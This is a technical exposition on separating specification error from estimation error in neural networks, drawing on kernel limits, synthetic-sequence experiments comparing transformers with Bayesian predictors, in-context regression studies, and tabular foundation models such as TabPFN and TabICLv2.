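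In linear regression, the cross term averages to zero if T is the best linear predictor for the test inputs. If the error of T were correlated with some function in the class, adding a small multiple of that function to T would give a better linear predictor, so T would not be the best. In a nonlinear class, the cross term may not average to zero. If it is negative, it can at most cancel E[(Q − T)²] when the network is in the class, because no member of the class beats T on average.

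In the three-term identity, the cross term is part of the estimation error, so a network can move closer to T and still do worse. Tang and her co-authors used this in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to collect. They added a preference for examples that push the fitted model in the direction opposite to its misspecification. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing examples only for being informative, representative or both.

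### How a wide network becomes regression with a fixed kernel

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how strongly an outcome observed at x′ should influence the prediction at x. According to *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), Radford Neal first connected kernels to untrained neural networks in 1996, and Arthur Jacot and colleagues extended the connection to training in 2018.

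An untrained network with one hidden layer of N units outputs a sum of N random contributions. The standard scaling makes the initial output weights of order 1/√N, so that this sum neither explodes nor vanishes as N grows. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as N goes to infinity. A probability distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process, so the infinitely wide untrained network is a random draw from one. The covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is an average over the hidden units, and with infinitely many units it no longer depends on the particular weights drawn.

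During training, the many small changes to the weights add up. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move to change the output by a given amount. In a very wide network the weights θ therefore stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation is accurate throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear in θ. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a list of features of x that training combines but never changes. Linear regression depends on its features only through their inner products, which here form the neural tangent kernel:

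K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

At infinite width, this kernel too is the same for every random start. If training minimises squared error in small steps, the result is kernel ridge regression:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the training outcomes, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and the matrix K holds the kernel values between the training inputs. The ridge δ is a penalty that keeps the fit from following the training outcomes too closely. The same formula gives the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with covariance K and noise variance δ. The infinitely wide network's prediction, T, is therefore a Bayesian prediction under a prior that the architecture fixes before any data arrive.

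*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 units were trained to learn a simple polynomial on a sphere. The wider the network, the closer its predictions stayed to those of the infinite-width kernel during training, and the closer its test error came to the kernel's. Widening reduced the randomness from having finitely many units, but could not make the network more accurate than the kernel.

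### What remains at infinite width

Any kernel divides functions into components φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with a strength λ that reflects how much weight the prior gives it. For the usual architectures, the prior gives more weight to smooth functions, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains. The regression function is a sum of these components, each multiplied by a coefficient v.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive how much of each component kernel regression learns from n examples. On average, the prediction contains the fraction

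L = λ / (λ + κ)

of the component. The number κ is the same for all components and solves

n = Σ λ/(λ + κ) + δ/κ

The expected squared error on new data is then

[n / (n − Σ L²)] × [Σ (1 − L)² v² + σ²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The derivation treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables, an approximation that matches experiments well.

Suppose κ is 0.01. A component with λ = 1 has L = 0.990, so the squared size of the missing part is (1 − L)², or about 0.01% of the component's squared size. With λ = 0.01, L is 0.5, and the missing part has 25% of the squared size. With λ = 0.0001, L is only 0.0099, and the missing part has 98%. The overall factor in front, which is always above 1, multiplies all of these. It accounts for variance, which arises because the method wrongly fits part of what it has not learned with other components.

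More data lowers κ. For example, if the components have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the hundredth has λ = 0.0001. With the ridge set to zero, κ is 0.01 with about 15 examples and 0.0001 with about 157. With the larger data set, the method learns half of the hundredth component.

Making the network wider cannot do this. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to a finite number of random features. A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The table applies the extended formula to noiseless data whose regression function is the hundredth component alone, with squared size 1.

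| Training examples | Random features | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 150 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 1.9 |
| 15 | Unlimited | 1.9 |
| 157 | Unlimited | 0.5 |

Increasing the number of features from 30 to 150 reduces the error a lot, but adding more barely changes it. Ten times as much data cuts the error by almost three quarters. With 15 examples, the error is higher than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. A well-chosen ridge penalty would lower it to about 1.0, but the method would still have learned almost nothing, and no number of features would help.

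Here T is the posterior mean after n examples, so T itself has more error when n is small. A small positive λ is a soft preference against a component, which more data can overcome, while λ = 0 excludes the component regardless of how much data there is.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* also gives a precise version of the 1992 argument about representation. With zero ridge, the values of L over all components add up to exactly n, and with a positive ridge they add up to less. Strengthening one component of a kernel therefore lowers L for the others. No kernel does well on every function, so the choice of kernel has to suit the task.

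### Why more features help when the ridge is tuned

The main theorem of *More is Better* is that, in random-feature regression, adding features or examples never increases the expected error, as long as the ridge is set to its best value each time. If the regression function has any learnable part, the error strictly falls. Infinite width is therefore best for every task. The theorem is about a formula for the error. The derivation of that formula is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched tests on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

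Error falls as width grows because a finite set of random features gives a noisy estimate of the infinite-width kernel, and more features give a better estimate. In the three-term identity, T is the kernel's predictor, and extra width brings Q closer to T. This improvement contradicts the classical warning that a model with too many parameters can fit complicated functions that predict badly. Error can fall at every width and still plateau, because the improvements can shrink towards zero while a large error remains, as they do in the table.

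Simon and colleagues also asked when it is best to fit the training data almost perfectly, noise included. They assumed that the strengths λ fall off as i^−α and the squared coefficients v² as i^−β, where i numbers the components. With a lot of data, a ridge of zero is best if and only if

relative noise ≤ (β − α) / (α(α − 1))

The relative noise is the noise variance divided by the error that a noiseless fit would leave. Since noise cannot be negative, β must be at least α, meaning the task is no harder than the kernel's prior assumes. Three standard image collections met this condition, and almost perfect fitting was best on them until the experimenters added noise to the labels. Fitting the noise can therefore be harmless, and even necessary, depending on how well the prior suits the task.

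### Why a narrower network can be better

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He studied Bayesian networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, on a problem with 20 inputs of four numbers each. A separate network with four hidden units generated the outcomes. To misspecify the model, he changed the inputs to the generating network but not to the models under test. He either multiplied the inputs by 100 or set all but the first number in each to zero. In both cases, adding hidden units improved predictions up to a point and then made them worse.

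The decline comes from the prior. Poor optimisation cannot explain it, because Aitchison did not train the networks. He averaged over 64,000 random draws of the hidden weights, giving more weight to draws that explained the data better. With hidden weights W and H hidden units, the kernel depends on the matrix WWᵀ/H. When H is small, this matrix varies a lot between draws, so the weighting can favour draws whose kernel suits the problem. As H grows, the law of large numbers makes the matrix nearly the same for every draw, so the weighting has little effect on the kernel. In a deep linear network, the variance of the kernel is roughly proportional to the number of layers divided by the width.

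The two results are compatible. The random features in *More is Better* are frozen at every width, so even a narrow network cannot adapt them. Aitchison's narrow networks can adapt their kernel, but they lose that ability as they are widened. Width therefore changes his networks' specification as well as their capacity, because the prior over functions is different at every width. T itself gets worse, so a plot of loss against width does not show a network approaching one fixed target.

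It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary networks. Aitchison knew of no reports that widening had made a network worse at classification. He also compared the kernels of a 34-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, with those of its infinitely wide version. The correlation between them was about 0.5 in the first layer and fell almost to zero in the last, where the trained network's kernel had come to resemble the class labels. So this network, though large, was far from the fixed-kernel limit.

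*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests two likely reasons why practical networks behave differently from the infinite-width limit even under the standard scaling: their width is finite, and people train them with larger steps than the theory allows.

### Wide networks that still learn features

The fixed kernel results from starting with output weights of order 1/√N, not from width itself. Simon, Kunin and their co-authors describe the main alternative, in which these weights start out of order 1/N. The output of an infinitely wide network then starts at zero, and the hidden weights have to move substantially to produce an output of normal size. As they move, the hidden units respond to different patterns in the input, which researchers call feature learning. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the matching rules for networks of any depth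 and named them the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

A small demonstration in the 2026 overview by Simon and colleagues shows the difference at a fixed width. A network with 200 hidden units learned to copy one with three. The loss fell whether the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1 or by 30. With a multiplier of 0.1, its hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three-unit network, but with 30 they hardly moved.

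An infinitely wide network can become a kernel method even when it learns features. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) proved this in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Unlike the fixed kernel of a network that doesn't learn features, this kernel depends on the training data. The parameter γ₀ controls how strongly the features change, and the fixed kernel returns as γ₀ approaches zero. In deep linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, the kernel strengthens only in the direction of the training labels, so the prior shifts towards the function the network has to learn.

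The fixed-kernel formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. At κ = 0.01, raising the strength of a component from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduces the share of its squared size that remains from 98% to 25%, without any more data. (This is only an illustration, since the formula assumes that the kernel does not depend on the training examples.)

Lauditi and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, using a network 5,000 units wide. The adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the fixed ones, except in a narrow range of small data sets, where adapting to so few examples led to overfitting. Watanabe (2026) found a similar advantage by mathematical analysis in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*. In a three-layer network with a large but finite hidden layer, training the input weights gives a smaller error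 on new data than keeping them fixed. The advantage can be especially large when the outcome depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Networks that find those directions provably need fewer examples than kernel methods, and fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

A designer can therefore remove a plateau caused by a fixed kernel without new inputs or more data, by changing the scaling or the size of the training steps. However, the new scaling has its own infinite-width limit, where the error still depends on the architecture, the data and γ₀. Feature learning also does not change the rest of the specification, including any restriction to a single bell curve.

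## Experiments in which the best possible predictor is known

With natural data, nobody knows the true distribution P* or can compute the target predictor T, so an experimenter can measure only the total loss. Experimenters who write the program that generates the data know P* and can compute T, which is the Bayesian predictor for the programmed family of sources. They can then measure separately how far T is from P* and how far the trained network Q is from T.

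### Measuring the gap in bits

Feder and Urbanke did this with sequences that were usually about a thousand tokens long. Every training sequence came from a source with fresh parameters, so across sequences a transformer could learn only the family of sources and the prior. The Bayesian predictor is given both from the start. Both predictors have to infer the current sequence's parameters from the tokens so far.

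The simplest sources were coins. One network trained on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every possible bias. On test coins of 20% and 80%, the first network's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so the first network gained almost exactly the advantage that the narrower prior gives a Bayesian predictor.

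The experiments compare predictors by their regret, the expected extra loss relative to a forecaster who knows the parameters. The Bayesian predictor's regret is KL(P* ‖ T). When the test source belongs to the training family, this regret comes only from having to learn the parameters, and it shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The transformer's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's is the estimation error, which Feder and Urbanke call the gap. Both predictors read the same test sequences, and the scoring uses the true probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the token that came up. This makes differences of a few thousandths of a bit measurable.

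### Larger networks close the gap inside the family

In the main family of experiments, described earlier, each token stands for a pair of symbols that follow independent chains. There are 64 token labels, so a predictor that uses this independence has to learn two 8 × 8 tables of probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table.

When the code linking pairs to labels was the same throughout training, a two-layer transformer's gap from the ideal predictor peaked at 0.124 bits. Two four-layer transformers, each twice as wide and with about six times as many parameters, trained on the same number of sequences and had peaks of 0.044 and 0.049 bits. By the end of the sequence, even the two-layer transformer was within 0.01 bits of the ideal, so a larger network could improve on it only slightly.

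The task is harder when the program also draws a new code for every sequence. This version has 16 labels, and the Bayesian predictor must average over about 259 million possible codes. The table shows the regret after 1,024 tokens in two training runs.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret in run 1 (bits) | Regret in run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
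| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs has a regret of 0.124 bits, so the two-layer networks had gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. Four times as much training barely helped them. The eight-layer networks removed nearly all of the excess, so it was an estimation error, although someone who had seen only the two-layer networks might have blamed a wrong assumption.

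The eight-layer networks' advantage clearly comes mostly from their size, but partly from training on four times as many sequences as the smallest networks. With 25.6 million training sequences each, going from two layers to eight cut the regret by 0.088 and 0.080 bits, whereas the extra training cut the two-layer regret by only about 0.014 bits. The training schedules also differed, so this division is not exact.

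In another family, all contexts shared an unknown preference for certain tokens. With equal training, the largest gap after 64 tokens fell from 0.220 bits with two layers to 0.040 with four. Eight layers and more training brought it below 0.007. These networks also used the shared preference where the Bayesian predictor does. In one setting, when a token appeared for the first time and there was no earlier example of what follows it, the preference lowered the Bayesian predictor's loss by 0.799 bits compared with uniform guessing, and an eight-layer transformer's by 0.793.

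Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, had already found a similar effect of size. They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on binary sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The context tree weighting algorithm gives the exact Bayesian prediction for such sequences. Larger networks of every kind had lower regret. On sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest transformer matched the Bayesian predictor, as did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. A network that copies T closely under training conditions may therefore copy it poorly elsewhere.

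Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs. The ideal predictor for this family is Solomonoff's, which no computer can calculate exactly, so they used an upper limit on the ideal loss, calculated from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. Every network had a loss below this limit, and larger networks generally did better. But the limit is loose, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss a still larger network could remove. The average loss may also hide large errors on rare programs, which Li and Teng's bound allows.

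### A wrong family leaves a floor

The scrambled labels described earlier show what happens outside the training family. In a smaller example, each token consists of two bits, A and B. A alternates between 0 and 1, and B is a fresh coin toss. If a predictor treats the bits separately, its loss soon falls to 1 bit per token, because it learns that A alternates. The tokens can be relabeled so that the first bit shows whether A and B differ, while the second still shows B. The sequence is exactly as predictable as before, but each bit on its own now looks like a coin toss, so the same predictor's loss is 2 bits per token. It never learns the connection between the bits because none of its hypotheses relates them.

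The general formula uses U and V for the two symbols in the current token, read with the old code, and U′ and V′ for those in the next token. The regret that remains after unlimited data is

R = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

Here H(U′ | U) is the average uncertainty about the next U for someone who knows only the current U. The sum H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) is the loss of the best predictor that treats the symbols separately. The last term is the loss of a forecaster who knows the source. In the two-bit case, R is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The formula follows from the rule that a posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. Here that hypothesis is the pair of separate chains with the correct values of P(U′ | U) and P(V′ | V).

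For the 64-label sources, the best separate predictor loses 5.345 bits per token and the informed forecaster loses 3.108. The difference is the predicted floor of 2.237 bits. Uniform guessing would lose 6 bits, so a perfect fit within the old family is only slightly better than guessing. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was still 0.062 bits above the predicted floor. It lost the same 0.062 bits at that point on unscrambled sources, so the excess probably comes only from having to learn two chains.

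By then capacity hardly mattered. Two four-layer transformers had regrets of 2.300 and 2.305 bits, compared with 2.309 for the two-layer transformer. Even their earlier advantage of 0.147 bits after 32 tokens was only about a fifteenth of the floor.

Feder and Urbanke also tested both predictors, which were set up for sources that never change, on sources that change partway through. After 256 tokens, the program replaced one or both chains with new ones from the same family. The next table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens.

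| Test source | Bayesian predictor (bits) | Two-layer transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| From the training family | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One chain replaced | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Both chains replaced | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Labels scrambled | 2.299 | 2.309 |

After a change, the old tokens keep misleading both predictors. But the new chains belong to the family, so this error fades as new tokens outnumber old ones. The error from the scrambled labels does not fade, however much data is added. In all four rows the transformer was within about 0.01 bits of the Bayesian predictor, whatever the source of the error. This is strong evidence for the division into two errors, because Feder and Urbanke did not fit the Bayesian predictions to the transformers' results.

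### When a poor copy beats its target

The floor applies to T, and an imperfect network can fall below it. Feder and Urbanke tested the network trained on 20% and 80% coins with a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The Bayesian predictor becomes nearly certain that the coin is a 20% coin and loses 0.151 bits per toss. After 256 tosses, the network was losing 0.130 bits per toss. A forecast of 21.2% instead of 20% would be enough to explain the difference. Such deviations can also increase the loss. When a coin switched from 20% to 80% after 128 tosses, the same network ended with a regret of 0.598 bits, compared with 0.569 for the Bayesian predictor.

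Raventós and colleagues found a much more systematic advantage in the regression experiment described earlier, where the training relations came from a fixed list. They compared each transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. The list predictor, built on the assumption that the relation is on the list, averages the listed relations with weights that fall exponentially with their squared errors on the examples. The other is ridge regression, which estimates the relation directly from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. It is ideal when new relations come from the Gaussian distribution that produced the list.

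Suppose the list contains the slopes 1 and 3, and the new slope is 2.2. With enough examples, the list predictor converges to 3, the listed slope closest to 2.2. A network that outputs 2.6 approximates the list predictor poorly, but its squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.64. As in the earlier squared-error example, the network's deviation from the list predictor offsets part of the list predictor's error.

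On relations from the list, where its prior is right, the list predictor still had a lower loss than the transformers with long lists.

Raventós and colleagues also tested relations halfway between two listed ones, which are far from anything in training. With 32 relations on the list, the transformer failed as the list predictor does. With 1,024 it beat the list predictor but fell short of ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression. To check whether the network had only memorised the list imprecisely, they replaced every listed relation with a small cloud of similar ones and chose the cloud size that worked best on new relations. The transformer still beat this blurred list predictor. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports the same pattern for examples without noise, with transformers matching the list predictor when there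 were few training tasks and outperforming it when there were many.

### Why the errors point towards the truth

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation for why a network would miss a wrong target in the right direction, which otherwise seems too convenient. The explanation is based on kernel regression, which learns the strong components of a function before the weak ones. Turnbull and Simon worked out the components of the list predictor.

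The strongest component predicts with the average relation on the list. The second strongest multiplies each example's outcome by its input and sums the results, which gives a rough estimate of the relation whether or not it is on the list. Weaker components pull the estimate towards the nearest listed relation, using finer statistics of the list such as how lopsided it is or how many extreme relations it has. Ridge regression does not need these weaker components, because a Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. A network that has learned only the strong components of the list predictor is therefore close to ridge regression.

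On this account, the network does well on new relations because it underfits. Its error on them should fall and then rise as it learns the rest of the list predictor. Turnbull and Simon saw this in networks with fixed random features. The error on new relations dropped below the list predictor's after 100,000 to a million training sequences and was rising again after about ten million.

They also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which can learn their own features. They kept every list at 256 relations but altered its kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how common extreme values are. With an ordinary list, the transformer approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. With kurtosis reduced to 30% of its usual value, memorising started later, and with it removed, the transformer never started memorising during training. This is better evidence than a correlation with list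 length, since the number of relations stayed the same. It suggests that longer lists help largely because they resemble a Gaussian distribution more closely.

The same explanation applies to the scrambled labels, where imperfect imitation did not help because simplifying a predictor for two separate chains still leaves a predictor for two separate chains. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's deviation from its target added 0.209 bits to a regret that was already large.

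### More capacity can undo the advantage

If underfitting produces the advantage, a larger network should lose some of it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found this in experiments with a similar design, in which wider layers moved transformers towards the list predictor. They model a network's forecast as a weighted average of the list predictor and the general one, with

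log odds of the list predictor = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the list predictor's advantage in training loss, and C is a penalty for the extra complexity of storing the list. The constants γ and α, and a third that sets the size of C, come from fitting the model to a network's forecasts. The penalty dominates early in training, so the network generalises, but the loss advantage accumulates and eventually outweighs the penalty. Wider networks had smaller penalties. With only these three constants, the model closely matched the networks' forecasts, including forecasts for conditions left out of the fit.

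For relations outside the list, the loss can thus fall below that of T as width increases, then rise back towards it. A designer who saw the loss rise might suspect a lack of data or poor optimisation, even though the network was getting better at its training task. Weight decay works in the opposite direction. Raventós and colleagues found that increasing it reduced the number of relations needed for generalisation but also worsened performance.

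Researchers disagree about whether a long enough list prevents memorising permanently. Raventós and colleagues argued that there is a real threshold, described earlier, above which further training moves a network towards ridge regression. The threshold did not move when they trained small networks four times longer, so they doubted that underfitting fully explained it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the threshold. Their networks drifted slowly towards the list predictor even with many tasks, and the time needed to cross over grew faster than the number of tasks.

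The later work makes a long delay more likely than a permanent switch. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that a network can always lower its training loss by specialising in a finite list, and Turnbull and Simon calculate that kernel regression eventually does so. A run that ends before the change looks the same as one in which the change would never come. However, Wurgaft and colleagues showed the slow drift in a task about drawing balls from urns, and Turnbull and Simon's calculation is for kernels, so neither directly refutes the result for transformers on regression. If the delay is longer than any feasible training run, it matters little in practice whether the switch is permanent.

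### What is missing for natural data

The networks of Feder and Urbanke had at most 26 million parameters and used alphabets of at most 64 symbols, and some comparisons rest on a single training run. Larger experiments could fix these limitations. A harder problem is that natural text has no stated family or prior, so nobody can compute T for it, and its entropy is also unknown. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, which we would need to do to tell whether a language model has been trained on enough of them.

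Language models may not have a Bayesian target of this kind. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. They cite Falck and colleagues, who found that language models violate a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy when the order of the observations carries no information. Even in the synthetic tests, a matching loss does not prove that the network performs Bayesian updating internally.

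The experiments also do not show how large the specification error of a practical model is. The floor of 2.237 bits is high because the experimenters scrambled all the labels, and a milder mismatch would have produced a lower floor. The experimenters could generate as many training sequences as they wanted, whereas a developer who runs out of text has an additional source of estimation error. Networks trained on simulations, including models for tabular data trained on synthetic tables, are an intermediate case, because their designers know the prior but the test data come from the real world.

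## Experiments with networks trained on simulated data

People also train networks entirely on simulated data and then apply them to real data. As in the Scientist AI proposal, they can generate as many examples as their computing power allows. The simulator makes up most of the specification, because T is the predictor that would be ideal if the real world worked like one of the simulated worlds. People can change T only by changing the simulator or training on something other than its output.

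### How a network learns to read tables

A hospital's table may have a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure, test results and whether the patient has a certain disease. The task is to predict one column, such as the disease column. The usual method fits a new model to each table. A prior-data fitted network, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the whole table as input, uses the rows with known answers as examples, and predicts the answers for the other rows without changing its weights. The best-known networks of this kind are the TabPFN series, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues began in 2023.

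During training, a program generates synthetic tables and hides the answers in some rows. If D is the rows with visible answers, x the features of another row and y its answer, training minimises the average of −ln Q(y | x, D). As *TabClustPFN* (2026) explains, the network thereby approximates the posterior predictive

T(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

where π is one possible process behind the table and p(π | D) is its weight given the visible rows. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's stated uncertainty therefore depends on the prior its designers chose.

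To generate a table, the program first draws a random structural causal model. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes this as a loop-free graph of causes and effects in which each variable is a noisy random function of its causes. The program picks some variables as features and another as the answer. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a richer generator with eight kinds of random function, including small neural networks, decision trees and smooth random curves. Each variable in its graphs is a list of numbers, and the table shows only some of these numbers, so the hidden ones act as noise. The program also discards tables on which a simple tree-based model cannot beat a constant guess. This check and a similar one remove roughly 35% of the classification tables in the first stage of training.

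For classification, the network outputs a probability for each class. For numerical answers, TabICLv2 outputs 999 quantiles, the values that the answer should fall below with probability 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 99.9%. The latest TabPFN divides the range of possible answers into bins and gives each a probability. Either output can represent the two peaks of the bus arrivals, so most of the specification error must come from the prior.

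### Stable predictions that may still be wrong

TabPFN's predictions kept improving as tables grew larger than any it was trained on, which its Bayesian motivation does not explain. Thomas Nagler's *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) addressed this. After training, the network is a fixed formula that turns a table and a new row into a prediction. Nagler therefore analysed its bias and variance over randomly drawn tables, as one would for any other statistical method.

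The variance of the prediction vanishes if the influence of each row vanishes as the table grows. Transformers meet this condition because they combine rows through attention, which takes a weighted average. The bias vanishes only if the prediction comes to depend on rows close to the new one, and the transformer design does not guarantee that. With more rows, the prediction becomes steadier but may converge to a wrong value. This failure is an estimation error if the prior covers the truth, because the exact posterior predictive would then normally keep improving.

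Attention has more trouble focusing on a relevant row as the number of other rows grows. It weights each row in proportion to e^s, where s is a relevance score. If one relevant row scores 8 and all others score 0, the relevant row gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 17% among 15,000. Qu and colleagues counter this by rescaling the scores with a learned factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of rows. In a test with one relevant row and 15,000 distracting ones, the rescaled network kept an accuracy of 100%, while accuracy fell without rescaling. On real tables, rescaling raised the network's Elo rating by about 100 points without making the network noticeably larger. Elo is computed from pairwise comparisons, as in chess, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of them.

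### New versions change several things at once

The newest version, as of September 2026, is TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the sizes of the whole series.

| Version | Largest supported table (rows) | Parameters of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 53 million |
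| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 220 million |

The second version had about a quarter of the parameters of the first but accepted ten times as many rows, so size clearly did not drive the early progress. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs doubled the width of the main transformer, but it also changed how the network encodes numbers, trained one network for both classification and regression, and revised the prior. The new prior generates more tables with many features or many categories, and tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 beat TabPFN-3 on every type of data in BeyondArena, a collection of difficult real tables, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra width. A faster version with 84 million parameters scored only about 40 Elo points lower on BeyondArena.

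Comparisons between developers' networks are no clearer about the effect of size. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) trained TabFM, a network with 409 million parameters, on synthetic tables alone. It scored 182 Elo points higher than the 28-million-parameter TabICLv2 on the classification tasks of TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 real tables. TabPFN-3.5 then beat TabFM by 84 points with about half as many parameters.

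### Changing the prior and keeping the network

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, ran a much better controlled test. They took several generators of synthetic tables and trained a separate copy of the same small network on 40,000 tables from each, with the same optimiser and computing budget. They tested each copy on real tables, 21 from the TabArena collection and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The scores are AUCs. For two classes, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

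| Generator of the training tables | AUC on TabArena | AUC on OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL, first version | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| New: one kind of mechanism per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| New: several kinds of mechanism per table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| New: all additions, from easy to hard | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Specification error explains only part of these large differences. The network trained with the oldest generator scored 0.576, little better than guessing, but the released TabPFN, trained for much longer on tables from that kind of prior, reached an average AUC of 0.86 in another group's tests on real tables. The old prior therefore allows much better scores. Networks probably learn faster from some generators than from others. The last row of the table also suggests this, since the most elaborate generator was not the best on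 TabArena, and Bouadi and colleagues attribute that to the small training budget.

Qu and colleagues trained TabICL for longer and replaced both its prior and its architecture. The new prior had the largest effect of any change they tested, but only with the new architecture. The old architecture with the new prior did no better than the original TabICL. The new architecture with the old prior did worse than the original, and its loss on real tables rose during the second half of training. This could happen if the network was moving closer to a wrong target. To confirm that, we would also need its loss on synthetic tables, because unstable training could cause the same rise. Whichever explanation is right, we cannot attribute a fixed share of the improvement to the prior, because its effect depended on the architecture.

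In *Mitra*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) measured how much a wrong prior worsens predictions on simulated data. They trained one network on each of six generators and tested each network on tables from all six. On tables made with extra trees (ensembles of highly randomised decision trees), the network trained on causal models had an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.871 for the network trained on extra trees. On real tables, the network trained on causal models did better, scoring 0.857 against 0.847. Training on a mixture of the two generators gave 0.866, and adding a third, gradient boosting, raised this to 0.870. Adding three more tree generators didn't improve the score further. A mixture gives weight to every process its components can produce, so it allows some processes that a single component would rule out, while still favouring others.

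In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well a prior covers real tables. They described each table by 21 numbers, such as the share of categorical columns and the strength of the link between features and answer. They counted a real table as covered if it was close enough to one of 1,024 synthetic tables. TabICLv2's prior covered 57.9% of the classification tables in TabArena, more than the three other priors they tested. Models with better coverage generally predicted better, but the association mostly disappeared after they removed each model's average coverage. The comparison cannot establish that coverage caused the better predictions, because it included only four models, which also differ in architecture and training.

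Training on real tables can also change the target. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training the finished TabPFN-v2 on a selection of real tables and reports better results than the original on most test datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that the architecture stayed the same. TabPFN-v2 had already trained on about 130 million synthetic tables, so the gain probably came from the real data and not simply from more training. But real tables are scarce, and developers have to keep them separate from the test data. TabICLv2 later outperformed a tuned successor of Real-TabPFN without training on any real tables.

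### Changing the size and keeping the prior

Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth of their network from 4 to 24 layers, training each version on 45 million synthetic tables from the same mixture of priors. Deeper networks did better on real tables, but the gains began to level off beyond 12 layers. Training beyond about 37 million tables brought little further improvement. Accuracy on real tables alone cannot show whether a wrong prior or noise caused this plateau.

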